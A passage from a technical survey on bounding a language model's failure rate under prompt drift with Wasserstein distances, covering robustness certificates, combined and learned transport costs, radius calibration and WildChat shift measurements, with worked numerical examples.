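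This guarantee applies to a generative model only when the model is given damaged prompts. The nominal rate must be measured on the same damaged prompts, and an arithmetic problem with half its words missing usually has no answer. With any smoothing method, a certificate for the smoothed system gives no lower limit on the original model's distance to failure, and the original model may fail after a single edit.

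### How close recent certificates come to generative models

Several of the certificates from 2025 and 2026 discussed here give partial guarantees, but none proves that an unmodified generative model, answering freely, won't fail within a given edit distance or sentence-embedding distance of a prompt.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that write text about an image by adding a classifier that sorts their outputs into classes. A text model's outputs could be sorted the same way, with "wrong answer" as a class, but the paper's certificate covers only changes to the image. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to the predictions of large language models, but it filters the input before computing the radius, so a distance on the original prompt would also have to account for how an edit changes the filter's output.

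Certificates from Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, apply to models of seven to eight billion parameters that answer with a class label as their first token. They limit how far a score moves when the prompt changes at random, for example through typing errors or new formatting. For m prompts, the movement stays within

**C + √(V m / φ)**

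with probability at least 1 − φ, where C is the largest average shift for any prompt and V the largest variance. The limit is loose for large collections: with m = 100, V = 0.01 and φ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 4.5. More importantly, a failing text one edit away is compatible with the guarantee if random changes rarely produce it. The certificate therefore can't supply a lower limit on the distance to failure.

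Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out two obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. A tokenizer can turn one character edit into several token changes, and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) removes the second obstacle by constraining the weights during training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the bound on the constant had to rise to 10^264, so dividing any realistic margin by it gives a radius of effectively zero.

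For embedding distance, *NLP Verification* (2024) encloses the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings in a geometric shape, then verifies a classifier on every vector inside it. The proof covers a text only if its embedding falls inside the shape, and the embedding of a new rewording may fall outside. The method also requires a model that works from the embedding alone, which a generative model doesn't. Huang and colleagues calculated in the CERT-ED paper that Text-CRS, an earlier smoothing method that works on word embeddings, has a radius of zero word edits for any text longer than two words.

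The remaining option for an unmodified generative model is to permit so few texts that the tester can run the model on all of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that allowing only replacements by neighbouring keys reduces the largest number of one-edit variants from 85,686 to 722 on AG-News and from 33,742 to 206 on SST-2. Testing all the variants of 1,000 prompts of AG-News length would then take at most 722,000 runs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text and fails on none of these variants, every prompt that it answers correctly is at least two such typos from failure, and a budget of 0.2 adds at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate.

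The same approach works with any distance, including one between sentence embeddings. If each prompt can be replaced only by one of 200 listed rewordings, running the model on all 200 gives the exact distance to failure, and the upper and lower limits on the failure rate are equal. This result holds only for the rewordings on the list.

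## Combining several costs and learning a cost from data

Every distance examined so far has at least one serious fault. Character edit distance puts faithful rewordings far from the original question, and sentence embeddings often put a negated version closer to it than a rewording. A tester who finds no single distance good enough can combine several or fit a new one to examples.

### Sums, larger values and penalties

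The table applies three combinations to invented distances between a prompt and three variants. The weighted sum counts each edit as 0.01 of embedding distance. The other two combinations divide the number of edits by 5 and the embedding distance by 0.3 to put them on a common scale, then one takes the larger result and the other takes the smaller.

| Variant | Edits | Embedding distance | Weighted sum | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
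|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Added "not" | 4 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Faithful rewording | 60 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 12.00 | 1.50 |

In a weighted sum, a small value of one distance can make up for a large value of the other. If the cost is instead the larger of the two distances, a text is close only if both are small. Both combinations satisfy the triangle inequality if the original distances do, but the rewording is still far away under either one.

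Using the smaller of the two distances as the cost brings the rewording closer, because only one distance has to be small. This cost can violate the triangle inequality, since a typing error and a rewording may each have a small cost while the direct move that combines them is large under both distances. The failure-rate formula does not require the triangle inequality.

All three combinations still put the sentence with the added "not" closer than the rewording, because both original distances do, and a formula that increases with both distances preserves any order they agree on. Combining distances therefore helps only where their errors differ. Correcting an error they share requires new information, such as a judgement of whether the meaning changed.

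A penalty can add that information. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) gives separate weights to changing a person's sensitive attribute and changing the label, and interprets the first weight as trust in the recorded attribute. Setting either weight to infinity forbids the corresponding change. For medical questions, a tester could likewise measure rewording by embedding distance and forbid any change to the dose.

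The penalty can also be finite. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds λ times a penalty to an ordinary cost when a move changes an earlier model's prediction. A larger λ expresses more confidence in that model and gives a ball inside the one for a smaller λ. For prompts, the penalty could apply to variants that a judge marks as changing the meaning. With λ = 1, the smaller-of-two cost of adding "not" rises from 0.80 to 1.80, which is higher than the cost of the rewording. A shift with an average budget of δ can then make marked changes to at most a share δ/λ of prompts, which is 2% for δ = 0.02 and λ = 1.

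A finite penalty suits an unreliable judge, because a harmless rewording that the judge marks by mistake gets a higher transport cost but stays possible. Wang and colleagues also point out that forbidding movement in too many directions leaves no movement at all. Similarly, a tester who forbids every change to a prompt gets the nominal failure rate at any radius.

### Separate budgets on one transport plan

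Instead of merging two costs, a tester can give each its own budget, for example an average of 0.2 edits and an average embedding distance of 0.02. A single transport plan must keep within both. Ichiba and Shi (2026), in *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport*, proved a duality theorem for any finite number of such budgets. For two costs c₁ and c₂ with positive budgets δ₁ and δ₂, it gives

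**worst-case failure rate = min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂ + E[ (1 − d(X, A))⁺ ] }**

where d(x, A) is the lowest value of λ₁c₁(x, y) + λ₂c₂(x, y) over all failing texts y. The theorem asks for much the same conditions as the single-cost version. It also requires the failure set to be closed, which always holds when texts are isolated points.

The formula resembles the one for a weighted sum, except that the weights come from the minimisation. Any fixed pair of weights gives a valid upper limit if the radius is the same weighted sum of the two budgets, and the separate-budget rate is the lowest of these limits. The tester therefore has to choose two budgets, without deciding how many edits equal one unit of embedding distance.

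The tester also has to record more when searching for failures. With one cost, the distance to the nearest failing text was enough for each prompt. With two, the nearest failing text by edits may not be the nearest by embedding, and a third text that is moderately close under both may be the nearest under the combined cost. The tester should therefore keep every failing text unless another one is at least as close under both costs. Certificates are easier to combine. If every failing text is at least a₁ away under the first cost and at least a₂ away under the second, then d(x, A) is at least λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂, which is enough for an upper limit on the rate.

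The separate-budget ball lies between two others. Let the larger-of-two cost be max(c₁/δ₁, c₂/δ₂), with a radius of 1.

1. If a plan keeps the average of the larger ratio at or below 1, it also keeps the average of each ratio at or below 1, so it meets both budgets.
2. If a plan meets both budgets, it meets each one alone, so the resulting distribution lies in both single-cost balls.

The larger-of-two cost therefore never gives a higher worst-case rate than separate budgets, and separate budgets never give a higher rate than either cost alone. The gaps arise because separate budgets let a shift move some prompts by a few edits that change the embedding a lot and others by many edits that barely change it, whereas the larger-of-two cost counts each move at whichever ratio is higher. The next section gives the sizes of the gaps.

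The first gap is limited, because separate budgets can increase the worst-case rate over its value at radius zero by at most twice as much as the larger-of-two cost can. Under separate budgets, the two ratios add up to at most 2 on average, so the larger one also averages at most 2. The worst-case rate is concave in the radius, so doubling the radius at most doubles the increase. If the tester limits every prompt's movement instead of the average, the gap disappears, because both ratios are at most 1 exactly when the larger one is.

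Ichiba and Shi stress that a single transport plan must meet all the budgets. Requiring only that a distribution lie in both single-cost balls is weaker. Suppose two new prompts replace two tested ones, and one pairing of old and new prompts is closer in edit distance while the other is closer in embedding distance. The new distribution can then lie in each ball through a different pairing, even though no single pairing meets both budgets.

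### Fitting a cost to labelled pairs

Decision makers often specify the transport cost in advance, as *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) observes. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, fit it to data instead. They use the Mahalanobis distance, a weighted form of Euclidean distance, and also describe a version for transformed data, which would cover embeddings. For texts x and y with embeddings e(x) and e(y), it is

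**d(x, y) = √[ (e(x) − e(y))ᵀ Λ (e(x) − e(y)) ]**

where Λ is a symmetric matrix of weights for which the expression under the root is never negative. With the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary Euclidean distance. The fit uses a set of pairs that should be close and a set that should be far apart. It minimises the sum of d² over the close pairs while keeping the sum over the far pairs at 1 or more. For prompts, the close pairs would be originals with faithful rewordings, and the far pairs would be originals with versions that people judged to mean something else.

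In an invented embedding with two coordinates, a rewording moves a text by 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and a negation moves it by 0.1 and 0.3. The Euclidean distances are 0.41 and 0.32, so the negation is closer to the original than the rewording is. If Λ may only weight each coordinate separately, the fit gives the first a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The rewording is then at a distance of 0.33 from the original and the negation at a distance of 1.

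The fit has also put any two texts that differ only in the first coordinate at distance zero. This can happen with embeddings of any length, because the fitting problem always has a best solution that puts all the weight on one direction, reducing each text to a single number. Adding a small multiple of the Euclidean distance, or the small edit term described earlier, separates such texts again. A full matrix also has too many weights for a few hundred judged pairs to determine, with 73,920 free entries for an embedding with 384 coordinates. Weighting each coordinate separately needs only 384 weights, and Cao's adjustment for negation used this form.

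Judges may find it easier to say which of two versions is closer to the original. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe how to fit a cost to such triplets of an original, a closer version and a farther one. They add a loss whenever the squared distance to the closer version isn't at least 1 below the squared distance to the other. They warn that a learned cost can make test error more variable. To reduce this variability, they assume that only a share of the triplets, such as 90%, is reliable, and minimise the highest loss over all subsets of that size. The subset with the highest loss consists of the triplets with the largest individual losses, which may well include the mislabelled ones, so the labels still need checking.

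*Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection* tested learned costs by training classifiers on six datasets of numerical features. Classifiers trained with the Mahalanobis cost had higher average accuracy than ordinary regularised logistic regression on four datasets and slightly lower average accuracy on two. These results show how well the trained classifiers generalise, but not whether the radius of a ball under a learned cost corresponds to a sensible amount of change.

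*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) is closer to the tester's task because it also uses a Mahalanobis cost to audit a fixed model. The cost ignores chosen "sensitive" directions, such as those along which a CV changes when the applicant's name suggests a different ethnic group. The auditor then looks for low-cost changes that raise the model's loss. For prompts, the ignored directions could be those that separate formal from casual wording, so a wide range of rewordings would have almost zero cost.

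Yurochkin and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in a learned cost, but they assume that the loss changes gradually with distance, whereas a failure either happens or doesn't. A simpler argument covers failure rates. If the learned cost never differs from the right cost by more than η, its ball of radius δ lies inside the right cost's ball of radius δ + η. With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the radius could in effect be 0.07, so a small radius needs a very accurate cost.

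### Training the cost against the loss

Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, adjust the cost to make the worst-case loss of a decision as low as possible. The decision might be how to divide money between investments. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Resample the data with replacement many times, and set the radius so that the ball contains most of the resampled distributions under the initial cost.
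2. Find the decision with the lowest worst-case loss under the current cost.
3. Calculate how a small change in the cost would affect that loss, and add a penalty if too many resampled distributions fall outside the ball.
4. Adjust the cost and repeat from step 2.

The penalty in step 3 stops the method from assigning a high cost to every move. In the portfolio experiments, the trained ball still usually contained the true distribution, but without the penalty the ball could shrink until it excluded that distribution. Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that the ball will contain the true distribution.

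In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) saw a similar collapse when training the radius instead of the cost. The full method covered 75.5% of outcomes, below its 90% target. Without the term that calibrates the radius, coverage fell to zero and the annual return fell from 26.3% to −10.6%.

This approach works badly for bounding the failure rate of a finished language model. The tester has no decision to improve, so training the cost can only lower the reported rate. The resampling check offers little protection, since the resampled sets contain only tested prompts. They reflect the uncertainty from a finite test set, but not how users might phrase things next year. A flexible enough cost could keep the tested prompts close to one another while moving every untested failing text far away.

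### A cost tuned to the model's failures

Tuning the cost can lower the reported failure rate without changing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails on no tested prompt, but 20% of the prompts are at distance 0.2 from a formal rewording on which it does fail. With a radius of 0.02, a shift can move half of these prompts to their failing rewordings, so the worst-case failure rate is 10%. The tester then fits a new cost, using the prompts and their failing rewordings as pairs that should be far apart, and the distance between them rises to 1. At the same radius, the worst-case rate drops to 2%. If the same 10% of prompts switch to formal wording, the model still fails on all of them, but the shift now has a transport cost of 0.1, so it lies outside the ball and the bound no longer covers it.

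The theorem holds for both balls, so the calculation is correct, and the high cost may have been chosen in good faith. Blanchet and colleagues deliberately assign high costs to moves that strongly affect performance in order to train better classifiers, and they can check the result against accuracy on new data. A tester who reports a worst-case rate has no comparable check, because a lower rate could come from either a sounder model or a more lenient cost, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Measuring real drift again under the new cost would undo part of the advantage, but only if some users have already begun to write formally.

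A milder version of the problem arises when the tester chooses between ready-made distances. The earlier test of whether failing variants lie farther away than surviving ones helps the tester understand a distance, but choosing the distance with the highest score favours the one that places failures farthest away.

The best approach is to fit the cost to judgements of meaning by people who haven't seen the model's outputs. A formal rewording that preserves the meaning then counts as close to the original, whether or not the model fails on it. The tester should also fix the cost, its scale and the radius before running the model on the prompts used for the bound. Scale matters because multiplying every distance by ten at the same radius has the same effect as dividing the radius by ten. One way to set the scale is to make the average distance between a text and its faithful rewordings equal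 to 1.

The prompts used to fit the cost, to check it and to calculate the failure rate should all be different. Held-out data can show that a cost has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't correct a cost tuned to the model's failures, so the source of the labels matters more than the split. If the model generally fails on formal wording, a cost fitted to those failures will also penalise formal wording in new prompts, and the failure rate calculated on held-out prompts will be just as misleadingly low.

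Even human labels can depend on the model's failures, for example if the tester found the pairs by searching for texts that break the model. To check for this, the tester can compare harmless variants on which the model fails with harmless variants on which it doesn't, before and after fitting. If fitting moves the first group outward much more than the second, the cost probably reflects the model's weaknesses. The tester can also publish the rate under the unfitted distance, so that readers can see how much of any reduction comes from the fit.

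### Trials on text

Ohnemus and colleagues run experiments on portfolios and linear regression, and Ichiba and Shi run theirs on finance and insurance. Guo proposes a learned transport cost but tests only a fixed Euclidean one, on share prices. None of these experiments uses prompts.

Parts of the approach have precedents in work on text. Morris and colleagues set similarity thresholds for word vectors and sentence embeddings, which amount to separate limits on each altered text. Cao's coordinate weights amount to a learned distance between sentence embeddings. Neither study used its distances as a transport cost, so it is uncertain how a learned or combined cost would perform in a Wasserstein bound on a language model's failures.

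## Setting the radius and comparing failure rates across distances

After choosing a distance function between texts and bounding each prompt's distance to failure, a tester still has to set the radius. The radius is in the units of the chosen function, so the tester can't compare failure rates across distance functions without first deciding which radii match.

### The same number in two units

The table adds an embedding distance to the earlier worked example, which measured distance in character edits. All its figures are invented. Each prompt can move to only one failing text, so both columns measure the same move.

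| Share of prompts | Edits to the failing text | Embedding distance to the failing text |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.8 |

A radius of 0.2 edits gives a worst-case failure rate of 6.2%, as before. With a radius of 0.2 in embedding distance, moving the whole 15% group uses 0.015 of the radius, and moving the whole 4% group uses 0.02. The remaining 0.165 is enough to move another 0.165/0.8 = 20.6% of prompts, which brings the worst-case failure rate to 40.6%.

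The model is equally fragile in both calculations, but there is no reason to treat a radius of 0.2 as the same amount of drift in each. In edit distance, it allows one edit in every fifth prompt. In embedding distance, it allows every prompt to move a tenth of the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1.

Rescaling solves only part of the problem. In their financial experiments, Ichiba and Shi divide each feature of a price path by its typical spread in a baseline sample so that features with large units don't dominate. Scaling each distance between texts by its average for faithful rewordings makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how far users' texts will drift.

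Some fields have a natural unit for distance. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares current and historical trial data with a cost that adds the difference in outcomes to the distance between the other variables, so moving an outcome by one unit adds one unit to the cost. Prompts have no such outcome, so the tester needs to set the scale from an observed shift instead.

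### Measuring one shift under every cost

Researchers use the radius to account for sampling error, drift, or both. In finance, *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) relies on a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability, although only a finite sample of it is known. *Error-Controlled Borrowing* treats the radius as an assumption about how far the historical data have drifted from the current data. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses one radius for both sampling error and moderate drift, and its protection holds only if the later distribution lies in the ball.

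For a bound on drift, the tester can measure a past shift under every cost and use the results as the radii:

1. Choose a past change that resembles the one the bound should cover. If the bound is meant to last five months, compare prompts from January with prompts from June.
2. Draw the same number of prompts from each month and clean both samples in the same way.
3. For each cost, compute the distance from every January prompt to every June prompt. Find the one-to-one matching with the lowest average distance. That average is the radius for this cost.
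4. Draw a second sample of the same size from January and compute its distance from the first. This is the same-distribution baseline.
5. Publish the baseline beside the radius.

With 1,000 prompts from each month, step 3 requires a million distances. If each prompt has 500 characters, computing them takes about 250 billion cells of Levenshtein tables. A tester who can't compute the best matching can use one that is easier to compute, because, as Blanchet and Murthy point out, any transport plan gives a valid limit for the radius. The best plan's transport cost can't be higher than that of the plan the tester found.

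The tester should use the same version of the cost for the radius and for the distances to failure. The relaxed Word Mover's Distance underestimates the exact one, so if the tester uses the relaxed version for the radius and the exact version for the distances to failure, the radius may be too small to cover the observed shift under the exact cost. Using the exact version for the radius and the relaxed one for the distances to failure is safe but loosens the bound.

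Budgets for edits and embeddings should come from the same transport plan, since a single plan has to meet both. Ichiba and Shi used simulated share prices to compare budgets from a common plan with budgets measured separately. In a scenario with sudden price falls, the separately measured budgets added up to 0.835, compared with 0.962 from a common plan. In their other three scenarios, the totals differed by about 6% or less. They use the separate values as an approximation that takes less computation, and note that these values generally don't guarantee coverage.

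A shift is easier to measure than a change between months when the tester knows which new prompt replaced which old one. Suppose 1,000 people type a question on a laptop and then type the same question on a phone. If the phone versions contain 200 edits in total and their embeddings move by a total of 20, the radii are the averages per prompt, 0.2 edits and 0.02 units of embedding distance. Both radii come from the same pairs, so they also work as joint budgets.

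The second is a change in the mix of users. Suppose a new group sends 5% of all prompts, and the other 95% keep their old distribution. A valid plan moves only 5% of the probability. If old and new prompts are on average 150 edits and 0.4 embedding units apart, the radii are 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 edits and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 embedding units. The embedding radius is the same as for the phone users, but the edit radius is more than 37 times as large.

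The age of the reference prompts matters too. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) studies data whose distribution drifts, and explains that a ball centred on all past observations gives too much weight to old ones, which are less representative of the next period. A test set drawn evenly from the past two years has the same problem. The tester can instead draw more prompts from recent months and measure the shift from that set.

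### Two samples from the same month

Two random samples from January contain different prompts, so the distance between them is positive even though nothing has drifted. If the samples share no prompt, every match takes at least one edit, so their edit distance is at least 1, five times the radius of 0.2. Different questions are usually many edits apart, so the baseline would be far higher.

Larger samples help less than one might expect. When one estimates an ordinary average, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n, whatever the number of dimensions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts this with the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source, where convergence gets exponentially worse as the dimension grows. For a distribution that spreads over d dimensions, *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*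 (2017) gives a rate of

**n^(−1/d)**

in high dimensions. Halving the gap then takes 2^d times as many prompts, which is 1,024 times as many for d = 10 and over a million times as many for d = 20.

The relevant d can be much smaller than the number of coordinates in an embedding. If all the embeddings lie near a curved surface with ten dimensions, d is about 10 even when each vector has 384 coordinates. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) applies this result to learned representations and suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension from the embeddings. Even when d is 10, though, larger samples help little.

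Differences in the mix of topics or languages add to the gap. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses this reasoning for a distribution made of well-separated parts. Suppose half of all prompts are in Spanish and half in English, and any two prompts in different languages are at least 0.6 apart. Two samples of 1,000 will differ in their share of Spanish prompts by about 1.8 percentage points on average. Matching the samples therefore requires pairing at least that share of prompts with prompts in the other language, so the samples are on average at least 0.018 × 0.6 = 0.011 apart, which is more than half of an embedding radius of 0.02.

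Kornhardt and colleagues give a baseline for their sliced distance between collections of texts by comparing real web text with other real text from the same source. With 5,000 texts in each collection, the baseline was 2.07, while text from an ordinary language model scored 22.2. The baseline is therefore small relative to the gap they want to detect. The error bound for their sliced distance shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts. However, the sliced value can be too small to use as a radius, as explained earlier.

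Setting the radius to the measured shift minus the baseline can remove most of the real drift. Suppose that, under the best matching, paired January embeddings are 0.6 apart, so the baseline is 0.6. In June, every embedding has also moved by 0.1, at right angles to the difference within its pair. By Pythagoras, the matched distance is now √(0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.608. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.008, although the true drift is 0.1. This example isn't contrived, because most directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another.

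The unadjusted value is safer because, on average over random samples, it is at least as large as the distance between the full distributions. This holds because averaging the plans for many pairs of samples gives a valid plan between the full distributions. However, the unadjusted value gives a large radius. At 0.608, the worst-case rate for an embedding distance is at least 30 percentage points above the nominal rate, provided that the model fails on some permitted text. If the January–June distance is barely above the baseline, the tester should report that the samples are too small to measure the drift. Knowing the pairs, or the share of new users, avoids this problem because most of the matching no longer has to be estimated.

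Well-separated distributions can make estimation faster. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) cites a rate of n^(−min(p,2)/d) for this case, where p is the power to which distances are raised before averaging. A radius that limits the average distance has p = 1, so this rate is no faster than n^(−1/d).

The tester can account for sampling error in the test set by adding a margin to the final failure rate, and keep the radius for drift. The failure-rate formula uses only one number per prompt, its distance to failure, so estimating the average in the formula is a one-dimensional problem. If the prompts are an independent random sample, a standard inequality limits the error in the share of prompts within any given distance of failure, for all distances at once. With 95% confidence, that error is at most 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 prompts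 and 1.4 for 10,000. The same margin applies to the worst-case failure rate at every radius.

### Natural shifts in WildChat prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* offers the most direct evidence on how much real prompts drift. In it, Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept 479,000 first prompts in English and compared samples of 1,000 across time, user groups and places. Their "months" are twelve equal-sized batches in time order, not calendar months. They grouped users by when they started using the service and how much they used it, treating each anonymised IP address as a user.

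They used four measures of shift and also compared 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection, which gives a same-distribution baseline.

| Comparison | MAUVE (lower means more shift) | Δ-score (lower means more shift) | Perplexity measure (higher means more shift) | BLEU (lower means more shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 |
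| Across places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 |

On all four measures, the shift is largest across places and smallest between user groups. The measures differ in how large these shifts are relative to the baseline, which is the shift between random samples. MAUVE shows much more shift between user groups than between random samples, whereas the perplexity measure, based on how well a fine-tuned model predicts the prompts, shows less. Reporting a baseline is useful because it reveals this difference.

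None of these values can serve as δ. MAUVE turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. Moving a prompt from one cluster to another changes the score by the same amount wherever it lands in the new cluster, and moving it within a cluster doesn't change the score. A score of 0.54 therefore doesn't correspond to any average number of edits or average embedding distance. Identical samples also score 1, whereas δ would be 0. Kornhardt and colleagues add that the score depends on the numbers of texts and clusters, and in their test it was still changing at 5,000 texts.

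A tester can measure the transport distances directly on the WildChat prompts, though the distance in character edits may be very large. In a small exploratory sample, Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts tended to be longer and had more formatting instructions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is at least their difference in length, so if the average prompt grew by 50 characters, prompts from the two periods would be at least 50 edits apart on average under any matching. In the worked example, a radius of 50 edits gives a worst-case failure rate of 100%.

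Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether shift is associated with worse performance. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of prompts, then had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of "oracle" models trained on prompts from the target period, group or place. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different user group lost 87% and won about 2%, although the shift between groups, as measured by MAUVE, was smaller than the shift over time.

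Some of this contrast comes from the design. For shifts over time, the oracle was trained on prompts from all periods up to the target period, so its training prompts resembled the other model's. For shifts between user groups, it was trained only on prompts from the target group. A model can also lose a comparison between two answers without failing in the sense of the bound, because both answers may be correct. The results are evidence that real shifts matter, but they don't give distances to failure or a failure rate for a fixed model.

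### One shift, four worst-case rates

Take the radii from the phone users, 0.2 edits and 0.02 embedding units, and apply them to the four groups in the first table.

With edits alone, the shift moves the whole 4% group and part of the 15% group, which gives 6.2%.

With embedding distance alone, the 15% group is closest to failure. Moving all of it uses 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 of the radius. The remaining 0.005 is enough to move 0.005/0.5 = 1% of prompts from the 4% group. The failure rate is then 1% + 15% + 1% = 17%.

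The ranking of the two groups reverses because edit distance and embedding distance measure different things about the same change. A prompt in the 4% group might fail after a two-edit slip that turns one word into another, such as "does" for "dose", which can move the embedding a long way. A prompt in the 15% group might fail when a synonym replaces a long word, which takes ten edits but hardly moves the embedding.

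With both budgets at once, let a be the share of prompts moved from the 4% group and b the share moved from the 15% group. A single plan has to satisfy

**2a + 10b ≤ 0.2 and 0.5a + 0.1b ≤ 0.02**

Using up both budgets gives a = 3.75% and b = 1.25%, so the failure rate is 1 + 3.75 + 1.25 = 6.0%. The dual formula for two budgets confirms that no plan gives a higher rate. With weights of 1/12 per edit and 5/3 per embedding unit, the combined distance to failure is 2/12 + 0.5 × 5/3 = 1 for the 4% group, 10/12 + 0.1 × 5/3 = 1 for the 15% group, and 4.67 for the last group. Only the prompts that already fail contribute to the average in the formula, which therefore gives 0.2/12 + 0.02 × 5/3 + 0.01 = 0.06.

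The joint rate is close to the edit rate because the worst shift under edits only slightly exceeds the embedding budget, at 0.0212 against a limit of 0.02. The worst shift under embeddings requires an average of 1.52 edits, more than seven times the edit budget.

The last option is the larger-of-two cost, with a radius of 1.

| Share of prompts | Edits ÷ 0.2 | Embedding distance ÷ 0.02 | Larger of the two |
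|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 15% | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 200 |

Moving the 4% group uses 0.04 × 25 = 1, the entire radius, so the rate is 1 + 4 = 5.0%.

These rates assume a shift of the same size as the observed one. The next table multiplies both radii by the same factor.

| Multiple of the observed shift | Edits | Embedding distance | Both budgets | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
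| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 20.6% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 25.6% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

When the embedding budget is at least twice the observed shift, it no longer restricts the joint plan, so the rate with both budgets equals the rate with the edit budget alone. Below that, adding the embedding budget can lower the rate considerably. At half the observed shift, the rate is 3.5% with both budgets, compared with 5.2% with the edit budget alone.

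The comparison also depends on which observed shift supplies the radii. For the new group of users, the radii were 7.5 edits and 0.02 embedding units. The embedding rate is still 17%. Moving the first three groups of prompts uses 1.58 of the edit radius, and the remaining 5.92 moves another 14.8% of prompts, which gives a rate of 34.8%. Edit distance now gives the higher rate, although it gave the lower one for phone users with the same model and the same distances to failure. A tester who picks the calibrating shift after seeing the rates can therefore choose which distance looks more favourable.

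### Carrying a bound from one cost to another

Sometimes a bound under one cost implies a bound under another. If c₁(x, y) ≤ L · c₂(x, y) for all permitted moves, then

**worst-case rate under c₂ at radius δ ≤ worst-case rate under c₁ at radius Lδ**

Any plan with an average cost of at most δ under c₂ has an average cost of at most Lδ under c₁. The ball of radius δ under c₂ therefore lies inside the ball of radius Lδ under c₁, so the highest failure rate in the c₂ ball can't be larger than the highest in the c₁ ball.

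For example, one character edit changes at most two words, so the number of word edits is at most twice the number of character edits. The failure rate at 0.2 character edits is then at most the rate at 0.4 word edits. With the word distances used earlier (one word for the 15% group, two for the 4% group and eight for the rest), this limit is 22.1%, which is valid but well above the true rate of 6.2%.

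In the other direction, suppose no permitted word is longer than 20 characters. Changing, adding or removing a word then takes at most 21 character edits, including a space. The failure rate at 0.2 word edits is therefore at most the rate at 4.2 character edits, which is 26.6%. The true rate at 0.2 word edits is 18.5%.

The rule gives almost no useful limit when applied to edits and embeddings. We can first use it to limit the edit rate by the embedding rate. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, and their embeddings, if they have length 1, are at most 2 apart, so L = 2 always works. The rate at 0.2 edits is then at most the rate at an embedding radius of 0.4. But if the model fails on any permitted text, that embedding rate is at least 1% + 0.4/2 = 21%, by the floor for bounded distances. The minimum distance of one edit limits the edit rate to 21% without any embedding, so the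 bound carried over from embeddings can't improve on it. In the worked example, the carried bound is 65.6%. A smaller L would require proof that no edit can move an embedding far, and ordinary encoders don't come with such proof.

In the opposite direction, L must be at least the largest number of edits per unit of embedding distance. If two different texts share an embedding, no finite L exists. Even without such collisions, two long texts that are 3,000 edits and 0.01 embedding units apart require L to be at least 300,000. An embedding radius of 0.02 then corresponds to at least 6,000 edits, and the limit is 100% for any collection of ordinary prompts.

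The inequality only has to hold for the distances from tested prompts to the failure set. In the worked example, embedding distance is at most 0.25 times the number of edits, and the number of edits is at most 100 times the embedding distance. These constants give limits of 21.9% for the edit rate and 21.05% for the embedding rate. But a tester who knows the distances to failure under both measures can calculate both rates exactly without the rule.

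### How loose a calibrated bound can be

A brief search found no published worst-case failure rates for the same language model under several text distances, which is weak evidence that none exist.

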